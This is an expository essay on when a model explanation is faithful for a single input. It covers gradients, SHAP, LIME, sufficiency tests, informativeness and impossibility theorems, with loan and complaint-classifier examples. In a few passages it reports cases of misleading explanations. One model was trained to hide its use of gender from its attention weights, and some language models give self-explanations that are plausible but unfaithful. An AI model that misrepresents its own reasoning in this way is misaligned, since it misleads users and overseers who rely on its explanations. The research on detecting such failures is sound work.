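# Testable conditions on individual inputs under which an explanation of a model is faithful

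## Faithfulness, and why it may differ from input to input

In machine learning, an explanation method takes a trained model and one of its inputs and returns a statement about why the model gave its output. This explanation may be a score for each feature of the input, a few highlighted words or a paragraph of prose. It is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes the model's computation, whether or not people find it convincing. Explanation methods exist because the models that predict best are often too complicated for even experts to interpret directly.

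Researchers usually judge an explanation method by its average performance over many inputs. Someone facing a single decision, such as a refused loan or a diagnosis, needs to know whether the explanation of that decision is true. The average is not enough to determine this, because a method can explain a model correctly on some inputs but not others. It is an open question whether anyone can check a single explanation, and what the check must include before a user can rely on it.

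### Three ways to explain an output

The gradient is the easiest explanation to state. It is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024), the idea is that a feature is important if a small change in it causes a big change in the output.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier uses of them together under the name SHAP. To score feature $i$, one takes a set $S$ of other features, asks how much the expected output changes when $i$ joins $S$, and averages that change over all possible sets:

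$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the values of the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The scores add up to the difference between the output on this input and the model's average output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Most models cannot take an input with missing values, so in practice the method fills them in from other data and averages the results. Removing or replacing features to see how the output changes is called masking.

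The gradient and the Shapley value can differ and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a linear credit model adds 2 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant's income is exactly average. Her gradient for income is 2, which is how many points her score would rise if she earned a thousand dollars more. If the features are independent, her Shapley value for income is 2 times the difference, in thousands of dollars, between her income and the average, which is 0. This value measures how far her actual income moved her score from the average. A reader who mistakes one for the other will misunderstand the model.

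Lay readers are most familiar with explanations that highlight a set of words. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which chooses the words by masking. It deletes random words from a text and records the model's output on each altered version. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model may use only a few words, and LIME highlights those. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

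LIME is another method whose success can depend on the input. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classes sepia-toned images as retro. LIME explains a prediction about an image by the presence or absence of patches, and no choice of patches can convey a tint that covers the whole image. If the same model recognised another photograph by an object in one corner, patches might work well. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation where a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. A model can be nearly linear around one input and highly non-linear around another.

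### Faithfulness is not plausibility

A highlighted text may show no sign of such a failure. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. That belief has legal consequences. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since an obviously odd one would at least have made the judge suspicious.

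Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) point out in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful and would convince nobody. An explanation made by asking people which features they would use themselves would be perfectly plausible but have no connection with the model. It is also hard to tell whether an implausible explanation is faithful. If a sentiment classifier's explanation highlights "the" and "a", the method may have failed, or the model may really rely on those words because of some accident in its training data.

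The judge's predicament is realistic. Lyu and colleagues describe work by Pruthi and others, who trained a model to put very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. Many people read attention weights, which are numbers inside the model, as a measure of each word's importance, so anyone who inspected them would have thought the model free of gender bias. Language models that explain themselves in prose raise the same worry. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with the concepts its explanations mention, and reports explanations that are plausible but unfaithful and likely to make users overconfident.

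Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of an explanation's quality, because people who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

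### The case against strict faithfulness

If people cannot judge faithfulness by looking, researchers need some other test. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rested on three assumptions, mostly unstated:

- The Model Assumption: two models give identical predictions exactly when they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful. So is an explanation that, when someone uses it to make predictions, departs from the model's own.
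- The Prediction Assumption: a model decides alike on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning on them is alike. A method that gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs is therefore unfaithful.
- The Linearity Assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. Under this assumption a map of importance scores can be faithful, and one can test it by erasing the parts with high scores and seeing whether the output changes.

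Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions as ones used in practice, without endorsing them. The Model Assumption in particular looks false. Lyu and colleagues object that different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list through different steps, so one explanation should not cover them all. The Prediction Assumption has a similar weakness. A spam filter may reject one message for its link and a nearly identical message for its attachment, and a faithful method ought to explain the two rejections differently. The erasure test also has a practical problem. Removing words may produce a text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

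One bad case is enough to refute a method with tests like these, but proving a method faithful is close to impossible because the proof would have to cover a vast number of inputs or the whole input space. Jacovi and Goldberg saw the literature filling up with counter-examples to one method after another. They expected the trend to continue because an explanation approximates the reasoning process and so, by definition, loses information. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more letters than boxes, some box holds two letters), the explanation and the reasoning will deviate on some inputs. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". Four years later, Madsen and colleagues found that the field was still alternating between proposing new methods and debunking them.

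Jacovi and Goldberg want a scale instead. One could grade a method by model and task, since it may work well enough for film reviews but fail for question answering. One could also grade it across the input space, by neighbourhoods of similar inputs or even by single inputs. If someone can say "with some degree of confidence" that the explanation of a specific decision is faithful, the method is usable for that decision, even if its explanations of other decisions are not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg left the definitions and tests to other researchers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) still describes the operational details of their framework as under-specified.

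### Does losing information make an explanation false?

The proposal is good, but the pigeonhole argument proves less than Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from it. If there are more possible reasoning processes than possible explanations, at least two different processes must share an explanation, but that explanation could still be true of both.

Three hypothetical models score messages as complaints, and each looks only for the words "late" and "refund". The first returns 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. The second returns 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. The third adds half a point for each word present. All three return 1 on a message that contains both words. If masking a word means deleting it, the Shapley values for "late" and "refund" are also one half each in all three models. The Shapley values therefore don't show how the models differ, even though they correctly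 state each word's average contribution.

The error comes from reading more into the scores than the formula supports. Reading "one half" as "without this word the score would drop by half" is correct for the model that adds half points. But the score would drop to 0 for the model that requires both words, and it would not change for the model that requires only one.

Other statements lose just as much information but are harder to misread. For example, "As long as both words stay in, the score stays at 1, whatever happens to the rest of the message" is true of all three models. It means that a set of features suffices for the output. *FAME* (2026) defines such a claim as valid exactly when no permitted change to the other features overturns the prediction. The claim leaves most of the computation undescribed, but that omission doesn't make it false on any input, and a method that returned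 only sets it had proved sufficient would never be wrong.

The argument does apply to explanations meant to give the whole reasoning process. If several processes share the same complete account, it can be right about at most one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg may well have had complete accounts in mind, since they define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues made much the same point in 2016, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model.

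Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, studied the soundness and completeness of explanations. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". An explanation that loses information cannot be complete in this sense, but it can still be sound. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, define soundness as truth to the model and completeness as how well an explanation carries over to similar cases. Under their definitions, too, an explanation can be sound for one input and useless for its neighbours.

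There are two reasons not to make too much of this escape. First, a modest claim may be true but too weak to help. "The output depends on the input" holds for nearly every model, so it is uninformative. In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, completeness was important for people trying to form an accurate picture of the system. Second, omission can mislead. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats readable prose explanations as lossy compression of the model's reasoning, and counts the result as potentially unfaithful if important elements drop out. That seems right wherever the reader will assume that the reasons given are the main ones. An account of a refused loan that mentions income but leaves out a decisive postcode may contain no false sentence and still falsely imply that no other important factor affected the decision.

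So the pigeonhole argument does not show that every method must fail on some input. Whether a given method fails, and on which inputs, depends on exactly what its explanations claim. Impossibility theorems do exist for particular kinds of explanation, and they need separate treatment.

### In general, on this input, and whether anyone can tell

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating three questions as one: whether a method is faithful in general, whether its explanation for a particular input is faithful, and whether anyone can tell if that explanation is faithful.

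A counter-example shows that a method is not always faithful, but it tells us little about whether a particular explanation is faithful. If a method is right on 95 inputs out of 100, most of its explanations are faithful even though the method sometimes fails. That average doesn't help a user who has one of the five bad explanations. For this reason, *Foundational Challenges* recommends that tests meant to catch the worst outcomes measure faithfulness in the worst case, or on high-risk inputs, instead of over the whole distribution. Some tests already work one case at a time. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), for example, gives a yes-or-no verdict on each observation and only then takes an average.

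Nothing in an explanation itself shows whether it is true. Anyone can check an explanation of a linear model with a few features against the model's weights, but a large network has no such simple reference. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that the true explanation depends on both the input and the model, and that in general nobody has it to compare with; if they did, it would itself be the explanation they wanted. Researchers therefore test what should follow if an explanation is faithful. For example, they check whether erasing the highlighted words changes the output, or whether an observer who has read the explanation predicts the model better on related inputs. Lyu and colleagues caution that tests of necessary conditions can only disprove faithfulness, although each test passed is some reason for more confidence.

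Ribeiro and colleagues sketched a check for single explanations in the paper that introduced LIME. LIME fits a linear model to a sample of altered inputs, so the misfit on that sample gives an estimate of how faithful the explanation is. They suggested showing this estimate to the user but left the idea for future work. The estimate would describe only the alterations in the sample, and the user would still have to decide how much misfit to accept.

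## What a checkable condition has to state

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to show LIME's users how poorly the linear model fits the sampled outputs, but they didn't state what a given misfit implies about the classifier. A user who learns that the average error is 0.05 still doesn't know what she can conclude about the classifier. A usable check also has to state what is true of the model being explained when the check succeeds.

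For a model $f$, an input $x$ and an explanation $e$, let $C(f,x,e)$ be a condition that someone can test, and let $Q(f,x,e)$ be the claim about the model on which the user wants to rely. A guarantee connects the two, either exactly or with a stated error $\varepsilon$:

$$C \Rightarrow Q \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Pr(Q \mid C) \ge 1-\varepsilon$$

As an example of the exact form, suppose a bank's model adds up points for 22 features and approves a loan at 45 or more. An applicant has 65 points from her income and payment record. The other 20 features are yes-or-no answers, and the worst answers would take off 15 points in total. The bank tells her that her income and payment record were enough for approval, whatever her other answers. Testing this by brute force would take more than a million ($2^{20}$) runs of the model. But because the model is a sum, the bank only has to check that 65 −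 15 is at least 45. That inequality is $C$, and it proves the claim for every combination of the other 20 answers.

*Why Not?* (2026) uses the exact form for a program that plans missions by solving an optimisation problem. When the plan leaves something out, the explanation lists the constraints that made it impossible to include. A solver can confirm that these constraints together rule it out, and that dropping any one of them would make it possible. This works because the program is an explicit list of constraints, which a neural network doesn't have.

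A probabilistic condition has to state what is random. The randomness may come from the check, if it tries a random sample of altered inputs, or from the inputs, if they are drawn from a population of cases. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines measures of faithfulness that depend on the distribution of inputs a system receives in use, and bounds the number of samples needed to estimate them. An estimate based on last year's loan applicants may therefore be wrong for this year's, even if the model and the explanation method haven't changed.

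A check's error rate is also different from the chance that an explanation that passes is false. For example, a check might pass every true explanation and 5% of the false ones. If only 100 of 1,000 explanations are true, the check will pass those 100 and 45 false ones, so almost a third of the explanations that pass will be false. Calculating the $\varepsilon$ in the formula therefore requires knowing how often the method's explanations are true before the check, as well as the check's error rate.

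### What passing and failing mean

The bank's inequality is a sufficient condition, so the claim is true whenever the inequality holds but may also be true when it fails. A looser check might use only the fact that no single answer lowers the score by more than 2 points, and so allow for a loss of 40. That would leave the applicant with 25 points and the check would fail, so she would have no guarantee even though the claim is still true.

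A necessary condition holds whenever the explanation is faithful, so testing it can only expose failures, as Lyu and colleagues cautioned. Most sanity checks are meant to test conditions of this kind. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known set by Adebayo and others, who replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones and recomputed the explanations. An explanation that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the model learned. Adebayo and others also trained models on shuffled labels, and several popular methods gave ambiguous heatmaps for them. They suspected that some methods were acting as edge detectors, tracing the outlines in a picture regardless of what the model had learned.

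An unfaithful method can easily pass such a test. A method that scrambled the weights into a meaningless heatmap would produce a different map for each model and describe none of them. Even a failure on a single input isn't quite conclusive, because the same explanation can be true of two different models on that input, as the three complaint models shared their Shapley values. The test gives better evidence about a method than about one explanation.

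Tests of written explanations have a similar limit. Many edit the input and check whether the model's new answer still fits its explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. If so, a verdict of "faithful" on one input is provisional, because the next edit may reveal an inconsistency.

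### Three choices behind a test

Researchers test faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace much of the disagreement to three choices: which changes to the input count, how to assess the model's response to each change, and how to combine the results. They write a measure of faithfulness as

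$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu_{x,e}}\bigl[\ell_{x,e}(\omega;s)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of the predicted class. Each comparison $\omega$, drawn from the distribution $\nu_{x,e}$, gives an altered input $x'$. The rule $\ell_{x,e}$ assesses the scores $s(x)$ and $s(x')$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form, all of which apply to feature attributions or highlighted sets of features.

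Two of the eight come from DeYoung and others. An explanation passes the "sufficiency" test if the score stays high when only the highlighted words are kept. It passes the "comprehensiveness" test if the score falls when the highlighted words are deleted. Take again a message that contains both "late" and "refund", and an explanation that highlights only "late". For the model that needs at least one of the words, the explanation passes the sufficiency test, because "late" alone still gives a score of 1. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because "refund" keeps the score at 1 when "late" is deleted. For the model that needs both words, the explanation fails the sufficiency test and passes the comprehensiveness test, because the score falls if either word is missing. Both tests are correct, since the first checks whether "late" is enough for a high score and the second checks whether it is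 necessary.

The problem remains if we combine the tests. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), which studies networks that take graphs as input, uses the harmonic mean of a sufficiency score and a necessity score. This mean is zero if either score is zero. Highlighting "late" would score zero on such a measure for both complaint models, even though it supports a true statement about each.

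Criteria can also rank explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model that scores 20 when all the features are present. The table compares three explanations that each highlight two features.

| Highlighted features | Fall in score when only these stay (smaller is better) | Fall in score when these go (larger is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 19 | 14 |
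| 2 and 3 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 14 | 19 |

Features 2 and 3 score best on sufficiency, while 3 and 4 score best on comprehensiveness. A third criterion, infidelity, is the average squared gap between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs. In this example, the changes come from removing one feature at a time, which lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An attribution with exactly those values has an infidelity of zero, the best possible value, but its top two features, 1 and 2, are the pair that comes last in both columns. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12 when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 alone score only 1.

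Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these criteria measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity more or less well. A highlighted set of features can mean "these were enough" or "without these the score would fall", and the highlighting doesn't show which. This seems right, so nobody can test such an explanation before deciding which of the two it means.

How an explanation will be used can help to decide what the condition should state. American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which picks the reasons by Shapley value. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments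 add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

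Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither would appear to matter. The legal duty to be accurate doesn't determine which interpretation to use.

How results are combined matters most for a guarantee. Seven of the eight criteria average the results, and the other computes a correlation. An average can be excellent even when one altered input in a hundred overturns the prediction, but a claim that nothing can overturn it, like the one *FAME* defines, depends on the worst result. The formula allows the worst result to be used, though none of the eight criteria does so. A yes-or-no condition also needs a pass mark, which the formula doesn't supply.

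All eight criteria use only the model's output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer also match the model's. As with the sorting algorithms, comparing outputs cannot establish a claim about internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a match means little without a stated level of precision and a way of measuring it.

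### Why not simply measure it?

One might object that these conditions are unnecessary, because anyone who can run the model can measure whether the explanation is faithful by changing the input and seeing how the output changes.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system that does this. A language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision, splits the draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by running the other model, with up to three tool calls per claim. One tool edits the input and reports the new decision. Another searches for an edit that changes the decision, and accepts it only after confirming the change by running the model. The main experiments explain programs trained to play Crafter, a game of gathering resources and making tools. To test the claim that a program made a stone pickaxe to get iron, the system can remove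 the iron from the game state and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe. It keeps claims that agree with the result, drops or rewrites those that conflict, and leaves out or qualifies those it could not settle.

Kim and colleagues call a tool inherently faithful when running the model decides whether the tool's central statement is true. For example, "In this edited state, the program chooses to sleep" is true exactly when the program, run on that state, chooses to sleep. The objection is correct for claims of this kind, because running the model is necessary and sufficient to check them, and no further theory is needed.

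A run can also settle some broader claims. One successful edit proves that some change to the input reverses the decision, and one counterexample refutes the claim that changing certain features never does. But a few successful runs cannot prove a claim about every possible change. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a decision with an edit does not prove that the decision has a unique cause or follows a stable rule, and warn readers not to take "verified" as a guarantee of global correctness.

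In Kim and colleagues' results, testing the claims in a draft explanation did not make it a reliable guide to nearby cases. To score an explanation, they have a language model read it and predict what the program will do in five edited game states. They then run the program on those states and count the correct predictions. Over 41 scenarios, explanations from the full system scored 0.46, against 0.20 for the best alternative, which is a large improvement, but more than half of the predictions still failed. Some failures may be due to the language model making the predictions, and Kim and colleagues say that the score is not the share of true statements in an explanation.

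Whether a test refutes a claim depends on how we read the claim. The system counts a claim as refuted if removing the supposedly critical feature leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose a message contains both "late" and "refund", and the complaint model needs only one of them. The rule would reject "the message counts as a complaint because it contains 'late'", since "refund" keeps the score at 1 when "late" is removed. The test correctly refutes the claim that the model needed "late", but not the claim that "late" was enough by itself, which is true.

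If there are only a few possible changes, one can test them all, and the measurements then amount to a proof. But the number grows quickly. A message with 20 words outside the highlighted set has about a million versions with some of those words deleted, which a small classifier could process. With 100 such words, there are about $10^{30}$. For features that vary continuously, the number is infinite. Beyond the smallest cases, a guarantee needs some reason to believe that the untested comparisons would give the same result. For the bank, the reason was that its model is a sum.

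### When a condition is worth having

A condition saves work only if checking it takes less computation than analysing the model in full. The bank replaced a million runs with one short sum. Partial checks also take computation. The system by Kim and colleagues used about 38,700 tokens (units of text) per question, compared with 14,900 for a version without verification.

The check must also not assume what it is supposed to test. Removing features one at a time relies on the Linearity Assumption that each contributes independently, so it may miss an interaction. In the complaint model that needs only one of two words, removing either word alone would change nothing, so both would appear irrelevant. Asking a language model to review its own explanation is more obviously circular. Kim and colleagues gave the system the same drafts but replaced the tests with a general instruction to reflect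 and revise. The revised explanations scored within 0.002 of the unrevised drafts. Explanations revised after testing their claims against the model scored 0.22 higher than those revised by reflection.

A condition may be sound but have low coverage. One that holds on only 2% of inputs gives no guarantee for the other 98%. The average coverage may also hide which inputs are left out. If the bank's inequality holds mostly for applicants far above the threshold, it will seldom help borderline applicants, who have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

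Finally, the claim must be strong enough to be useful. A proof that all the features together suffice, for example, would not help. How much a claim must contain depends on the user. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who will waste effort if the explanation lists a feature that doesn't matter, with a scientist studying protein interactions, who can weed out false leads but would not want to miss a real one. A test can also measure the wrong property. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one network describes a model's internal activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from the description. The reconstruction could be accurate even if the words were a private code that no person could read, in which case the description would pass the test without teaching its reader anything about the model.

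## Why an explanation at a single point guarantees little

A statement about a model can be true and easy to check without adding to what the reader already knew. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) defines when an explanation adds information, and proves that several popular methods add none by this definition if the model could be arbitrarily complicated. To learn more, the user needs further information about how the model behaves around the input.

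### What a reader can rule out

The definition starts from what the reader already knows. She may know that the model belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear models. She also knows the output $f(x)$ on her own input. The models that fit this knowledge form the set

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x) = f(x)\}$$

She then receives the explanation $E(f,x)$ and can discard every model for which the method would have returned a different one. This leaves

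$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x) = f(x) \text{ and } E(g,x) = E(f,x)\}$$

An explanation is trivial if it doesn't let the applicant discard any model. Günther and colleagues give the example of an "explanation" that repeats the output, as if a bank explained a refusal by saying that its model's output was "refuse". This tautology is perfectly faithful. It depends on the model, is specific to the input and cannot be wrong. But the applicant already knew the output, so she cannot discard any model. An explanation that someone invents without looking at the model is also trivial, however plausible it sounds, because it would be the same for every model in the class.

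An explanation guarantees little if it rules out just a few odd models. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above \$40,000, and returns a fixed value at the end of each path. Its output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. An applicant who learns that the gradient is zero at her input can rule out trees with a threshold exactly at her income, where no gradient exists, but a tree with a threshold one cent higher is still possible.

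For this reason, Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. One draws $n$ inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and finds the function in the class that agrees best with the labels. The complexity is the average agreement over all draws:

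$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\sigma}\Bigl[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Bigr]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the coin toss for input $x_i$, and the supremum is the best agreement the class can achieve. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit every labelling has complexity 1. A class with one function has complexity 0, because a fixed function agrees with coin tosses as often as it disagrees. An explanation is informative when $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$.

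### A straight line and a line with wiggles

Suppose the credit model that adds 2 points for every thousand dollars of income has no other features. If the applicant knows that the model is linear, her score and the gradient determine the whole function. $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ then contains only one line and has a complexity of 0, while $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains many lines through her score and has a positive complexity, so the gradient is informative.

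Now suppose she knows only that the model stays within about a hundredth of a point of some straight line. With income $x$ in thousands of dollars, the model might be

$$f(x) = 2x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The second term is too small to notice in a score, but it makes the gradient $2 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −8 and 12 about every six dollars of income. An applicant at the lowest point of this cycle would receive a gradient of −8. This is correct for a tiny change in her income, but any raise of more than ten dollars would increase her score.

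Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is uninformative for such a class at every input in the interior of the domain. They take any sample with random labels and the function in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ that fits it best. They then change this function within a tiny neighbourhood of $x$ so that its gradient at $x$ matches the explanation but its value at every sampled input stays the same. The changed function belongs to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ and fits the labels equally well, so the explanation hasn't made the class any less flexible. The same argument works for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1.

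A limit on the size of the gradient doesn't solve the problem, because the slope could still change abruptly next to the input. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it can change, which is a bound on curvature. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, a standard result in calculus gives

$$\bigl|f(x') - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot(x'-x)\bigr| \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$$

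Suppose the applicant's gradient is 2 points per thousand dollars and changes by at most 0.1 for each thousand dollars of income. For a raise of \$5,000, the gradient predicts a gain of 10 points, and the bound limits the error to 1.25, so she would gain between 8.75 and 11.25 points. Without the bound, the gradient would guarantee nothing about any income other than her current one.

### Which methods fail, and what repairs them

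Günther and colleagues find a similar pattern in other methods. One is the anchor, a rule such as "income above \$60,000 and no missed payments", chosen so that most inputs satisfying it get the same prediction as the input being explained. The anchor's precision is the share that do. Another is the counterfactual explanation, an altered input that gets a different prediction. In practice, programs search for a nearby one, which may not be the nearest.

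| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions with bounded gradients and curvature; polynomials of bounded degree with bounded coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | trees of any depth |
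| Any counterfactual | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth; functions with a Lipschitz bound |
| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. It makes a counterfactual informative if the user also learns the model's exact score at the counterfactual, since nearby inputs must then get the same prediction.

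The result for SHAP is more surprising than the one for the gradient, because SHAP averages the model's output over large parts of the input space. The SHAP scores for an input depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the one being explained. A deep tree can give each sampled input a tiny region that avoids those shared values and hardly affects the average, so it can fit any labels and still produce the given SHAP scores. SHAP is uninformative even for models that add up a separate function of each feature, if those functions can be trees of any depth. In such a model SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, but only at the explained input's values, and the contribution can be very different at nearby values.

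The two explanations in the table that work for large classes both describe a region. If an anchor has precision 1, the model makes the same prediction for essentially every input that satisfies the rule. Every input closer to $x$ than the nearest counterfactual also gets the same prediction as $x$.

One can also add a region to an explanation that lacks one. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as the original explanation together with a radius $r$ and a rate $\delta$. For any two inputs within distance $r$ of the original input, the explanations differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between those inputs. The gradient alone is uninformative for differentiable functions with bounded gradients, but adding $r$ and $\delta$ makes it informative for all of them. The curvature then needs a bound only around the original input, not everywhere. Later sections describe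 ways to certify such a neighbourhood.

### How much the results prove

Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. They find it hard to imagine that such explanations could be appropriate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives some people affected by AI decisions a right to an explanation. Their conclusion seems right when the explanation is a gradient and the model could be any differentiable function, because the gradient at one input doesn't constrain the model's output at any other input.

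For anchors, the conclusion is too strong, because a guarantee with a stated error probability can be useful even where the explanation counts as uninformative. Suppose a bank approves 99% of the applicants who satisfy a certain rule. By the definition, an anchor with this precision is uninformative if the model may be a tree of any depth, because computing Rademacher complexity means choosing the best-fitting function after drawing the sample. For any sample of applicants, some tree approves 99% of all those who satisfy the rule but still matches coin tosses on the sample, by giving each sampled applicant a tiny region. The bank's model is fixed before the next applicant arrives. If she comes from the same population and satisfies the rule, she has a 99% chance of approval, which most people would call tangible information.

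The definition can also be too generous, because it counts an explanation as informative if it reduces complexity at all. For example, a bound on curvature makes the gradient informative under this definition, even if the bound is so loose that the gradient is useless once the input changes by a dollar. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure how much information an explanation provides, or how much a user needs.

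They claim more broadly that a model must be simple if it has useful explanations for all inputs. They call this an informal conjecture and describe their paper as a first formalisation and proof, but they prove it only for particular kinds of explanation and particular classes of function. They also show that nearest counterfactuals are informative at every input for every differentiable function, however complicated. This seems to contradict the paper's title, but "useful" in the conjecture has to mean more than "informative". If a model's decisions flip every few dollars, the nearest counterfactual is at most a few dollars away and guarantees nothing beyond that distance.

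The conjecture also concerns explanations for all inputs. A complicated model may be smooth around some of them, and these results don't rule out a good explanation there. Even where the model is nearly linear, the gradient alone is uninformative, because a model that fluctuates wildly nearby could have the same gradient at that point. The user also needs to check that this model is smooth around this input. A condition that holds for only some inputs can provide that check without requiring the whole model to be simple.

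### Scores that must add up

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, reach a similar result by asking what a user can infer from a score. They study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output over some reference data, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which multiplies a feature's distance from a reference value by the average gradient along the way.

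In their set-up, the user wants to know how the output would change if one feature moved slightly from its present value. She might want to decide between "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls", using only the attribution. Her test has a specificity, the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and a sensitivity, the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over the models that fit the hypothesis. For every complete and linear method, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

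$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so the user cannot be sure of doing better than a guess.

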